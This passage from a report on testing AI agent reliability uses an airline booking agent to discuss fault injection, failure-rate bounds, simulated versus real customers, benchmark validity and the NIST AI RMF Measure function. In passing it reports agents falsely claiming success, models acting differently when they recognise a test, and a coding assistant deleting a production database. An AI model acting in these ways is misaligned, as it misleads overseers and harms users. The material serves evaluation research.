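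The full version of Xu's software has several protections against this. It checks that the action is authorised and records it in a ledger before sending it. Each request carries a key so that the ticket system can detect and ignore repeats (*idempotency*). After a crash, the software checks in the ticket system whether the action took place (*reconciliation*). It marks an action as complete only after saving a sealed record as evidence.

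Xu compared this version with three simpler ones and with versions that lacked one group of protections. The test used ten classes of fault, including crashes at several points, lost responses and failures to save the evidence. A separate database counted what actually happened to the tickets and cases. Xu ran the trials on a Windows computer and a Linux computer, with 7,513 on each. The table gives the main results, which were the same on both.

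| Outcome | Full version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Action took effect more than once | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler version |
| Action took effect but the ledger has no final entry | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger steps |
| Correct recovery after a restart | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger steps |
| Unclear whether the action took effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |

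The result in the last row explains the paper's title. Without reconciliation, no action took effect twice, but after each of these crashes the software could not tell whether the action had happened. The ledger result in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because a version that skips the ledger steps would not be expected to have a final ledger entry.

The protections slowed the system so much that the full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When Xu made the full version fail to save its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved.

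### What freezing gains and loses

Every version received identical proposals, so none could look better because an agent happened to make easier requests or check more often. All 44 planned comparisons gave the same counts on Windows and Linux, which would have been very unlikely with a live agent.

However, freezing the actions did not guarantee that the planned fault occurred in every trial. In 500 trials on each computer, Xu could not verify afterwards that a response had been lost or delayed as planned, and therefore counted the results as unknown. A second experiment added receipts to confirm that the fault had occurred. When a response was lost or delayed, each simpler version repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while the full version never repeated it.

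There is also less evidence than the number of trials suggests, because replaying the same proposal adds little new information. For the repeated actions in the second experiment, a test that treats every trial as independent gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹. But the trials came from only 12 cases, of which eight favoured the full version and four were tied. If the eight were independent and equally likely to favour either version, the chance of all eight favouring the same one would be 2 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.8%. That is still decent evidence for this software, but it comes from a single-author preprint without peer review or public data, and the author built the software.

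A more serious limitation is that the experiment can't show how an agent would react to a missing response. A live agent might read the ticket, tell the customer that it is unsure, or try again with slightly different text. Changing the text could defeat the protection against repeats, because the software computes each key partly from the content of the request. Yagubyan found that agents do vary the arguments of their calls. Xu's test can therefore help an airline choose how to execute and record its agent's actions, but it can't show whether the agent will check a reservation before promising anything.

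*UndoBench* (2026) keeps the agent live and interrupts its actions before, during or after a change to the data. It pairs each faulty run with a normal one and accounts for whether the agent can do the task without the fault. If the fault occurs before anything has changed, the agent can safely send the request again. If it occurs partway through a change with several steps, idempotency keys on individual calls are not enough. For example, if a flight change has cancelled the old seat but not yet booked the new one, somebody has to decide how to repair the booking.

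### Starting every agent from the same error

A compromise is to keep everything the same up to a certain point and let the agent act freely from there. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made on their own in existing benchmarks, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. It restored the database and the conversation to the moment just after each mistake and let 12 models continue, for 5,760 runs in total.

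Each model continued once without help, once after a notice that an earlier action had been wrong, once with the wrong action pointed out, and once with instructions for repairing it. Unlike in SSCBench, the tester decided which runs received the information, so the results don't depend on which agents chose to look.

In the customer-service tasks, the models corrected the mistake in 9 of 455 runs without help, 11 with a notice and 14 when told which action was wrong. GPT-6.1-sol made all of these corrections. The other 11 models corrected nothing until they had repair instructions, which raised the total to 54. Failing to notice the mistake was therefore not their only obstacle.

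Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 mistakes, proved that 15 had none, and could not settle the other 57. No model succeeded in any run on 12 of the 57 mistakes with a demonstrated fix. To recover fully, an agent had to correct the mistake, finish the task and, where there was a customer, admit the error. GPT-6.1-sol had the best result of the 12 models, recovering fully in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with repair instructions.

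The shared starting point makes these comparisons fairer, but most runs continue from another model's conversation. An agent that would have asked which phone line the customer meant has to continue from the actions of a model that didn't ask. Only complete runs can measure how often the agent would have reached that point by itself.

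## Whether test results predict reliability in use

If an airline's agent handles 300 complete flight changes in testing without a failure, standard statistics gives an upper limit on its failure rate with next month's customers, provided that the tests resemble the airline's daily business. The three groups of evaluators' second disagreement is about whether the tests do resemble it.

### What 300 runs without a failure can promise

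If an agent fails each run independently with probability p, the chance that n runs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which for 300 runs is 0.99%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software trained by trial and error, uses the same formula with other confidence levels in place of 0.05. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this shortcut, the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

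Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. A tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), showing a failure rate of one in a billion takes roughly three billion runs without a failure.

Each failure during a test increases the number of runs needed to support the same claim. To claim a failure rate below 1%, a tester needs 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one failure or 628 with two. These figures assume that the tester fixed the number of runs beforehand. A tester who keeps adding runs until the upper bound on the failure rate looks low enough gets another chance to pass by luck at each check. *CORE-RL* recommends extending a test only while certification still seems feasible, which saves runs but requires a bound that stays valid however often the tester checks. *How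 Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses such a bound, which modestly increases the number of runs needed.

These calculations also assume that deployed runs come from the same distribution as the test runs. Suppose 5% of real chats involve something the tests left out, such as a group booking. The 300 clean runs provide no evidence about those chats, which could all fail. The bound for all chats is then 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%, and more runs of the same tests could not bring it below 5%.

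Even when the tests include every kind of task, an agent's success rate in use can differ from its test result if the mix of tasks is different. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that software projects accepted 84% of agents' changes to documentation but only 55% of their changes to improve performance. An agent with these rates would have 81% of its work accepted if nine in ten of its tasks were documentation and the rest were performance, and 58% if the proportions were reversed. A company that knows its own mix can reweight the test results to match, as long as it has enough test runs of each kind of task.

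### Estimating what the tests missed

A tester can estimate from the test runs alone how much of the agent's behaviour they have not yet seen. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, makes this kind of estimate for fuzzing, in which a program runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to find errors. He treats each distinct behaviour of the software, such as a path through its code, as a species, and uses ecologists' methods for estimating what a survey has missed.

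For an agent, the species could be the sequence of tools it calls. Suppose a tester runs the agent 200 times and finds 34 sequences that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed with I. J. Good while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, gives the chance that the next run follows a new sequence:

U ≈ f₁/n = 34/200 = 17%

Here f₁ is the number of sequences seen exactly once and n is the number of runs. In 34 of the 200 runs, the sequence appears in none of the other 199, so it would have been new if that run had come last. The next run will be compared with 200 earlier runs instead of 199, so its chance of producing a new sequence is also about 34 in 200. Böhme cites a proof that the estimator's mean squared error is below 1/n, which for 200 runs means a typical error of less than about 7 percentage points.

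The sequences that appear exactly twice help to predict what further testing would achieve. If there are 12 of them (f₂ = 12), a common estimate of the smallest plausible number of unseen sequences is f₀ = f₁²/(2f₂), or about 48. After m more runs, the chance of a new sequence would be

U(n + m) ≈ (f₁/n) · (n·f₀/(n·f₀ + f₁))^(m+1)

With another 200 runs, it would fall from 17% to about 8%. Ecologists advise against extrapolating much beyond twice the original sample size. Böhme checked these methods on six open-source programs, over 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found the estimates reasonably accurate. These were ordinary programs, not agents, so anyone testing agents should check a forecast like this one against the next batch of runs.

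The 17% does not predict the failure rate, because an agent can follow a new sequence and still leave the database correct, or make its usual calls and fail by refunding the wrong amount. If none of the 200 runs failed, the 17% is an upper limit on the failure rate, as Böhme argues. But the zero-failure formula gives a tighter limit of 1.5% from the same runs, so the airline does not need the 17% limit.

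The estimator is more informative about failures if the tester counts kinds of failure instead of tool sequences. If four kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 200 runs, dividing four by 200 gives an estimate that about 2% of further runs would fail in a way the tester has not seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an estimator of this probability that remains valid when testers decide during testing whether to continue.

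The answer also depends on which runs the tester counts as the same. Nearly every run may be new if the sequence includes every argument, but almost none will be if it includes only which tools the agent used. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which covers machine learning systems in general, recommends categories that capture differences relevant to reliability. It also treats a category as poorly covered if the tester has seen it fewer than a chosen number of times, so a single observation isn't enough. For the airline, a useful category might be whether the agent re-read a reservation before confirming a change, since SSCBench found that this varied between runs of the same case.

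Coverage is harder to control when testing agents than when fuzzing. A fuzzer chooses the inputs, but a tester of agents chooses only the starting conditions, and the agent chooses the sequence of tool calls. A tester who wants more runs in which the agent cancels a flight before booking the new one can write tasks that make this order more likely. But if the tester forces the calls, the run no longer shows what the agent would choose. The tester therefore has to measure coverage after the runs. Adding tasks in response to earlier results also changes probabilities that the estimate requires to be constant, so the tester should compute the estimate from a batch with a fixed mix of tasks.

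The estimate also covers only conditions that the tests can produce. Böhme compares this with a net that cannot catch species smaller than its mesh. If every test booking has one passenger, the 17% includes no family bookings, however many runs the tester adds. Testers can find out how much such gaps matter only by comparing test results with results from outside the test.

### Code that passes its tests

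METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared automated test results with maintainers' reviews of code written by AI agents. An agent passes the SWE-bench Verified benchmark if its repair satisfies a set of automated tests, but in a real software project a maintainer also has to accept the change. METR had four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 changes by five AI models, including 265 changes that had passed the automated tests.

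The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so that 100% meant maintainers approved a model's changes as often as the human-written ones. Even after this correction, the models' approval rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their benchmark scores. METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

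Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points, so almost a third of that gap reflects how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were with everyone. Some of the remaining rejected changes did not fix the reported fault or broke other code, which are failures by any standard. Others were too long or ignored the project's style, neither of which the automated tests checked.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally be able to respond to a reviewer. METR therefore does not claim that the models were unable to produce acceptable code, and suspects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR also found weak evidence that approval rates were rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but the evidence disappeared when it looked only at models that were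 the best available when they were released.

Benchmark scores can also be too low. OpenAI notes that the tests in such benchmarks come from one human fix and may reject a different fix that works equally well. METR checked for this in 27 reported faults and found one where the automated tests rejected a change that a maintainer would accept.

Records from real projects look more favourable. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 changes that five coding agents submitted to projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and found that the projects accepted 71.5% of them. This is compatible with METR's findings, because people chose which tasks to give these agents and could ask for revisions. Acceptance rates ranged from 43.0% for Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI Codex, but the agents also worked on different tasks.

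Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of reliability. Half of the decisions on Codex's changes took less than an hour, so reviewers may have given some changes little scrutiny. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 accepted repairs by agents in which acceptance was a weak indicator of the code's later quality. METR's experiment is the better check on the benchmark because it put the same changes through both the tests and maintainer review.

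### Web agents and live sites

One comparison is often cited as a warning about benchmarks for web-browsing agents. Several developers had reported success rates close to 90% on the WebVoyager benchmark. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) then tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Four succeeded on 28% to 31% of the tasks, Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3% and OpenAI's Operator on 61.3%. At least two people judged every run.

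WebVoyager also uses live websites, so the move from a simulated web to a real one does not explain this drop. Its tasks were easier and covered only 15 websites. Xue and colleagues built a deliberately simple agent that searched Google and opened a result to look for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from the new benchmark. WebVoyager's automatic grader also counted too many attempts as successes, partly because it accepted agents' false reports of success.

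Because live websites change, 47% of the 650 tasks the team checked from an older collection no longer worked or had an outdated solution. The team also left out sites that block automated visitors, which made the test easier than everyday browsing. It told the agents not to use Google, which may have made the test harder.

Not all later scores on the same tasks were higher. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 12 models in two scaffolds, and the best combination, GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold, reached 42.3%. That was above the 30.7% SeeAct had reached with an older model in the earlier study, but below Operator's 61.3%. Operator used a different scaffold, so the lower score doesn't mean that web agents got worse. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

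### Simulated customers and real ones

τ-bench allows a cleaner comparison, because testers can replace the simulated customer with a person and keep everything else the same. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people per task. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. The team then had 31 language models play the same customers. With most of the general-purpose models the agent did better than with people, and with one it reached 77.8%.

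The difference is larger when the agent must succeed repeatedly. If every task had the same chance of success, a 77.8% success rate would give a pass^4 of 0.37, and a 63.6% rate would give 0.16.

The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the real ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's messages, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. The simulators also tended to supply all the relevant details at once, where a person might give only a first name and mention a return. Zhou and colleagues believe this cooperation made the agent's job easier. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. Instructions based on the team's findings made one model resemble people less overall.

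*UserProxyBench* (2026) casts some doubt on this explanation. It tested an agent based on GPT-5.5, and changing only the model playing the customer moved the agent's average score from 0.644 to 0.796. The simulators' most common fault was revealing information too early, but the agent's success rate was only about 4 percentage points lower in conversations where this happened, and in many cases it was higher. The rate was about 52 points lower in the rare conversations where the simulated customer departed from its assigned goal. Neither study varied these behaviours one at a time, so it is still unclear why real customers are harder to serve.

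The human customers' ratings of the conversations also differed from the grading program's. Of the conversations that the program marked as failures, the customers considered 70.6% successful. Of those it marked as successes, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the program misses much of what customers care about. That is reasonable for the 33%, but customers cannot see the database. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that their flight has changed, the customer may leave satisfied, so many of the 70.6% could still be real failures.

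*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an older agent, GPT-4o, on 18 shop tasks with people in four countries. The team had first run every shop task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%, so the average with simulated customers was 50%. The average with participants in the United States was 45.2%, but the simulated success rates were too low for some tasks and too high for others. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulation had always failed, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five.

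The first of these errors comes partly from how the team chose the tasks. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row in about a third of cases, and would then do better on almost any repetition. The choice of tasks does not explain the drop from 60% to 39% as easily.

The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of conversations) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), and the simulation predicted results less accurately for the latter group. An airline can therefore have an accurate average success rate for all its customers and still misjudge how reliably the agent serves some of them.

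Participants in both studies were playing a role, and someone whose own holiday depends on the change may be more patient, or angrier, than someone doing a paid task. Still, the experiments show that replacing only the customer can change a τ-bench score by more than 10 percentage points. Copying the customers and tools perfectly would not solve the problem of models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

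### Where test scores do track use

Tests seem to show which of two versions is better more reliably than they predict how often either will succeed. *OWE-Bench* (2026) used long engineering tasks in which agents could test their work on some cases while others stayed hidden. In both physical engineering and machine learning, choosing the attempt with the best visible score brought 71% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have. But visible scores were higher than hidden ones by 13.0 points in physical engineering and 15.2 in machine learning. Each field had only five tasks, and the gap could be larger in real use because the hidden cases were still part of a benchmark.

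Two other studies compare offline results with results from real users. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an agent that proposes strategies for a company to try on its users. An independent language model scored the strategies without seeing their outcomes, and the company compared the scores with the results of live experiments. The correlation with the live results was 0.668 for the overall score and 0.742 for the correctness score. When one strategy had helped and another had harmed, the overall score ranked the helpful one higher about 87% of the time, which is good enough to decide which strategies to try first. However, the scores measure the quality of the agent's proposals, not how consistently the agent works.

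*UserArena* (2026) compared simulated shoppers with real ones in a live experiment on two ways of ranking products. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the real difference in how often people clicked under the two rankings, and the next best specialised simulator reproduced about 30%. Two general-purpose models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overestimated the difference. A shop that relied on the best simulator would have chosen the same ranking as in the live experiment. The study tested only one pair of rankings, so it can't establish how often a simulator picks the right one.

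To check systematically whether test results predict reliability in use, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes measuring how well a benchmark's ranking of agents matches their ranking on tasks outside it, but it has not yet tested the idea. Zhou and colleagues suggest a cheaper check for customer service. Testers would compare agents on all tasks with simulated customers, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and report whether the ranking stays the same.

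A test that ranks two agents correctly may be enough for an airline to choose between them, but not to decide whether to let the chosen one issue refunds unattended, because the better agent may still fail too often.

### Keeping the agent within tested conditions

A company can restrict an agent's use to what it has tested, instead of making tests resemble every possible use. It gives the deployed agent only the tools, software versions and permissions that were part of the test, and tests again when any of them changes.

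Makers of automated vehicles define an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, such as types of road, weather, traffic and times of day (*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, 2026). Doing so limits dangers that arise even when no component has broken, for instance because a camera misreads an unusual scene. The international standard ISO 21448:2022, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, deals with these dangers. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) cites it together with a 2023 ISO standard that sets out a shared vocabulary for describing the domain.

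*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the idea to AI systems in general. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. Most assessments of other AI systems don't state comparable limits. For the airline's agent, the domain might consist of one version of the model and scaffold, the six tools, refunds up to $50, and changes to single-passenger bookings.

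Some of these limits are easy to enforce. The scaffold can reject a call to any other tool, block a refund of $60 and stop if the booking system replies in an unfamiliar format. This works even if the agent's instructions don't mention the limits. Enforcing them also leaves fewer cases to test. For example, going from 10 tools and 8 calls to 4 tools and 5 calls cuts the number of possible sequences from 100 million to 1,024.

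Other limits depend on understanding the conversation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists 52 candidate uses for agents in finance and says an agent should notice when a request falls outside its own use. For example, a market research agent should refuse to act on a margin call, a demand that an investor deposit more money. But an agent can fail to notice such a request. In the Princeton study, even the best agent was only moderately good at a related skill, telling which tasks it had got wrong. The company should therefore test the agent on requests just outside its domain as well as those inside it, and let the scaffold enforce every limit it can.

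The company also has to decide what happens when the agent leaves its certified domain. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that all guarantees lapse at that point, and that the system should then move to a safe state planned in advance. For a car, this might mean pulling over. For the airline's agent, stopping halfway through a flight change may not be safe, so the scaffold would have to complete or reverse the change before passing the customer to an employee.

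Restriction cannot make deployed runs identical to test runs. The airline controls which tools the agent can call, but not what customers write, when seats sell out or how long an outage lasts. Even for cars, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* considers it impossible to list every situation, so tests must focus on the essential ones. Restriction therefore removes the differences the company can control and leaves the rest to field tests and monitoring.

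### What the restrictions cost

Every limit makes the agent less useful. If 60% of the airline's 20,000 weekly chats fall within the tested domain, employees still have to handle the other 8,000. An agent with a single approved booking tool can't book flights when that tool is down, even if another tool would have worked. And if a domain is narrow enough to test thoroughly, an ordinary web form may be able to handle almost all of it.

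Many companies already accept this kind of trade-off. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners, in which 68% of the agents in use took at most 10 steps before a person had to step in. The survey found that developers deliberately limited their agents' independence to keep them stable. It shows how common such restrictions are, but doesn't measure how many failures they prevent.

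Testing again after each change adds to the expense, but it is hard to skip because a change outside the model can matter as much as a new model. *AlphaEval* (2026) built 94 tasks from companies' real requirements, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 on them in one scaffold and 53.45 in another. An airline that updates its agent every week and wants to renew the 1% bound on its failure rate each time needs about 15,600 runs a year, all without a failure.

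A company that only needs to track an agent's average score can test it on fewer questions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, using records of 574 earlier benchmark runs. Choosing questions based on the agent's previous answers reproduced the full benchmark score to within about 1 percentage point on average with 200 questions, or 38.5% of the total. In practice, the agent's company uses a fixed selection of easy and hard questions, which is simpler to run.

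With an error of 1 point, the airline could detect an update that makes the agent noticeably worse, but it would miss an increase in wrongly cancelled bookings from one in 1,000 to five in 1,000. To rule out such an increase before release, it would need about 600 runs of the relevant tasks after every update, with no failures. If one run failed, it would need about 950 runs in total.

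## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks evaluators to measure

An airline looking for official US guidance on testing its agent would probably start with NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The framework is voluntary and meant for every sector and every use of AI. Its four functions are setting policies and responsibilities (GOVERN), working out a system's context and risks (MAP), assessing those risks (MEASURE), and deciding which to act on and how (MANAGE).

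Each of the 22 subcategories in the MEASURE function describes a result, such as documented test sets, and leaves the method open. NIST (2023) stresses that organisations may choose among the subcategories rather than treat them as a checklist, and that people should use their judgement to set metrics and thresholds. The *Measure* chapter of NIST's online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions for each subcategory, and these are also voluntary.

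### Recording the test and what it could not measure

Under subcategory 1.1, organisations choose metrics for the risks they have identified, starting with the most significant. They also document any risk or aspect of trustworthiness that they will not or cannot measure. In the Playbook, NIST suggests giving a reason for each omission and listing the metrics that the organisation considered but didn't use.

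One such risk for the airline might be a wrongly cancelled booking in one chat out of 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the airline would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. If it can do only 1,000 runs, it should record that it could not measure the risk at that level.

An agent can also create gaps that the tester could not list beforehand. In SSCBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro received no evidence against the booking tool's false report in any of its 30 main runs. Those runs therefore did not test how it handles such evidence, and a tester would discover this only by reading the trajectories. Testers need to review the list under 1.1 again after the runs, a step that NIST doesn't spell out.

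Under Measure 2.1, organisations document their test sets, metrics and testing tools. These tools are the tester's own software, not the functions that an agent calls. The Playbook recommends documenting every possible aspect of a measurement so that others can repeat it. For an agent, this should include the scaffold, because the same model can score very differently in a different scaffold. It should also include the exact wording of the replies from the functions it calls and the instructions to any simulated customer. The tester also has to keep the trajectories, because even a complete list of starting conditions doesn't determine what the agent encounters in a run.

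### What counts as similar conditions

Under Measure 2.3, organisations measure a system's performance, qualitatively or quantitatively, and demonstrate it "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". NIST doesn't define "similar". In the Playbook, NIST cautions that tests on fixed data can only predict a system's effects from an approximation of how people will use it. It recommends testing in conditions that haven't been optimised and documenting how those conditions differ from deployment.

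Testing a system that reads X-rays under conditions similar to deployment mainly means giving it similar X-rays. For an agent, "similar conditions" could mean the conditions it starts in or those it encounters as it works, and the tester controls only the starting conditions. For example, an agent that re-reads each reservation before confirming a change will have evidence that an agent that never does so lacks, both in the test and with real customers. Forcing both agents to encounter identical conditions would make the test less like deployment.

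The earlier formula for the probability of a trajectory gives a workable reading. The starting conditions x vary from customer to customer, and E governs how the tools and the customer respond. If the agent, the mix of x and E are the same in the test as in deployment, the distribution of trajectories is also the same, including all the conditions that the agent brings about itself. The airline therefore has to reproduce its customers' requests and its systems' behaviour, and the conditions the agent encounters will follow from them.

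The match has to extend to small details, such as the interface cue whose removal changed the results in SSCBench.

The airline can't observe E directly, but it can compare trajectories from the test with trajectories from a pilot. Let P_test and P_use be the two distributions. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event A:

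δ = max over A of |P_test(A) − P_use(A)|

Failure is one such event, so the failure rate in use differs from the rate in the test by at most δ. Nobody can calculate δ for whole conversations, but any single feature of the trajectories gives a lower bound. Suppose the agent re-reads the reservation before confirming a change in 90% of test runs and 75% of pilot runs. If sampling error is negligible, δ is at least 0.15, so the upper bound on the error in the test's failure rate is at least 15 percentage points, though the actual error may be much smaller. Comparing features can show that two sets of conditions differ, but it can't prove that they are similar, even if ten features match.

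### Monitoring what happens inside a run

Under Measure 2.4, organisations monitor the behaviour of the system and its components in production. The Playbook is more specific here than under Measure 2.3. NIST suggests comparing production metrics with the same metrics from testing, checking statistically whether inputs or outputs have shifted, setting alerts, and collecting real cases for later tests.

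An agent's behavior can change without any visible shift in its inputs or outputs. After an update, an agent may stop re-reading reservations even though customers send the same messages and get the same confirmations. The wording of Measure 2.4 is broad enough to cover tool calls, but evaluators have to think to include them.

The Playbook mentions control limits, which apply easily to this example. If the agent re-read the reservation in 90% of test runs, the share in a random sample of 200 production runs would have a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. A common choice is to raise an alert at three standard deviations, which here means below 83.6%, so a week at 82% would trigger one.

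The alert shows only that the agent's behaviour has changed. To find out whether bookings are wrong, the airline has to compare them with what customers wanted, because the agent's record may contain no sign of an error.

### Showing that the agent is reliable and safe

Under Measure 2.5, organisations demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far its performance generalises beyond the conditions in which it was developed. This boundary is of little use to an airline that buys its model from another company, because the airline doesn't know those conditions. In the Playbook, NIST suggests a better boundary, the operating conditions for which the organisation will validate the system. It also suggests watching for use outside those conditions and logging each attempt. These operating conditions are similar to the operational design domain of an automated vehicle.

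To assess reliability under Measure 2.5, the Playbook suggests that organisations establish or identify reliability measures, document them, and use standard statistical methods to test the variance and reliability of the system's outcomes. Neither the Playbook nor the framework specifies a number of runs or an acceptable failure rate, or explains how to choose the time period that NIST's definition of reliability requires.

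The Playbook also recommends assessing a system's variance, for example with confidence intervals. A tester who runs each task only once could do this correctly and still miss unreliable behaviour. A consistent agent and an erratic one that both have 60% accuracy would have the same standard error, so the result doesn't show which one fails unpredictably.

Subcategory 2.6 asks organisations to evaluate the system's safety regularly and to show that the remaining risk is within their tolerance and that the system can fail safely. The suggested actions, the Playbook's closest match to fault injection, include stress tests under high load, tests that recreate past incidents and near-misses, and *chaos engineering*, in which testers deliberately disrupt parts of a system. A tester of coding agents who followed the advice on past incidents would recreate the situation in which Replit's assistant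 deleted a production database.

Evaluators still have to interpret "fail safely" for an agent that makes several changes in a row, because stopping halfway through rebooking a flight can leave the customer without a seat. They would have to interrupt the rebooking at each step to find out where stopping is safe.

The Playbook allows for the methods that the three groups of evaluators favour, which are measuring variation, changing the conditions and observing real use. NIST doesn't rank them or suggest how much of each is enough.

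### Filling in 2.3 and 2.5 for a booking agent

Suppose the airline wants to let its agent change single-passenger bookings. The table uses invented results to show two ways to document subcategories 2.3 and 2.5.

| Entry | Thin answer | Fuller answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment setting (2.3) | Airline customer service | Changes to single-passenger bookings in English, with six tools and refunds up to $50 |
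| Test conditions (2.3) | A public benchmark with a simulated airline | 300 requests sampled from past chats, copies of the airline's own tools, and timeouts as frequent and as long as in its logs |
| Performance (2.3) | Average score from one run per task | 97% success in 1,200 runs, with the share of runs that met a timeout and the share that re-read the reservation |
| Differences from deployment (Playbook, 2.3) | The data are simulated | Simulated customers are more cooperative than real ones, and no other passengers buy seats during a run |
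| Reliability (2.5) | The average score with its standard error | All four runs succeeded for 92% of requests |
| Limits (2.5) | Results may not apply in other settings | No evidence on group bookings, other languages, outages of more than an hour or later versions of the model, scaffold or tools |

Running each of the 300 requests four times gives a fuller answer. In this example, 276 requests succeed every time, 16 fail once, 4 fail twice and 4 fail three times, which makes 36 failures in 1,200 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 96.0% to 98.0%. But the four runs of a request tend to have similar results, so the tester should calculate the interval from the 300 requests' individual success rates, which gives a wider range of 95.7% to 98.3%.

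The airline also has to estimate how many failures to expect over a given period. If it handles 12,000 such chats a week and the test represents them well, a failure rate of 3% means about 360 failed chats a week. NIST lets the airline decide whether that is tolerable. That would depend on how many of the failures are unnecessary transfers to an employee and how many are lost bookings.

Both columns contain a measured performance and statements about conditions and limits. The framework sets no threshold for similarity, although a strict reader could object that a benchmark with another airline's rules and tools isn't similar to this deployment. Because the framework is voluntary, the airline doesn't have to convince an assessor, and it could publish the thin answer and claim to have followed the framework.

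### For and against general wording

NIST released the framework about two months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies used agents like the airline's, but subcategories 2.3 and 2.4 apply to such agents as written. Requiring pass^8 would have made no sense for software that always gives the same loan application the same score. A required benchmark would have become outdated even sooner, as the original τ-bench results did.

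Defenders can also argue that the thin answer ignores much of the text. Under Measure 2.13, NIST asks organisations to evaluate whether their metrics and test processes are effective, and under Measure 4.3 to use field data to identify improvements or declines. In the Playbook, NIST recommends assessing the external validity of every measurement and favours measurements that reveal clusters of serious failures as well as averages across test cases. An airline following all of this would need to do more than run a public benchmark.

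This defence works for an organisation that wants to find its agent's weaknesses, but it is weaker for one that wants a favourable document as cheaply as possible. A customer or business partner may not be able to tell which kind of organisation they are dealing with. Numbers would be better placed in documents for particular kinds of system than in the framework itself, because the same numbers could not suit both a loan-scoring program and a booking agent.

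### Generative AI and benchmark tests

NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), from July 2024, adapts the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. Under Measure 2.5, it advises against extrapolating a system's performance from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal assessments. This rules out relying on a few impressive demonstrations, but evaluators could still rely on a fixed benchmark alone, because it is systematic.

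NIST's draft AI 800-2 deals directly with benchmarks for both language models and agents, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft in January 2026. NIST says automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective but considers them useful when time, expertise or money is short.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists comparability between models, external validity, controlling costs and optimising performance among the draft's principles for designing a test. For an airline's agent, the first two can conflict. Giving every model the same scaffold and tools makes the results comparable, but external validity favours testing with the scaffold and tools the airline will use, where a different model may do best.

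The draft treats the number of trials per test item as a setting, and Princeton University objects that the draft presents this choice mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. That treatment is reasonable when the goal is an average score, since a fixed number of runs gives a better estimate when it covers more tasks instead of repeating the same ones. But an evaluation of consistency needs repeated trials, because without them the tester can't see whether the agent is consistent.

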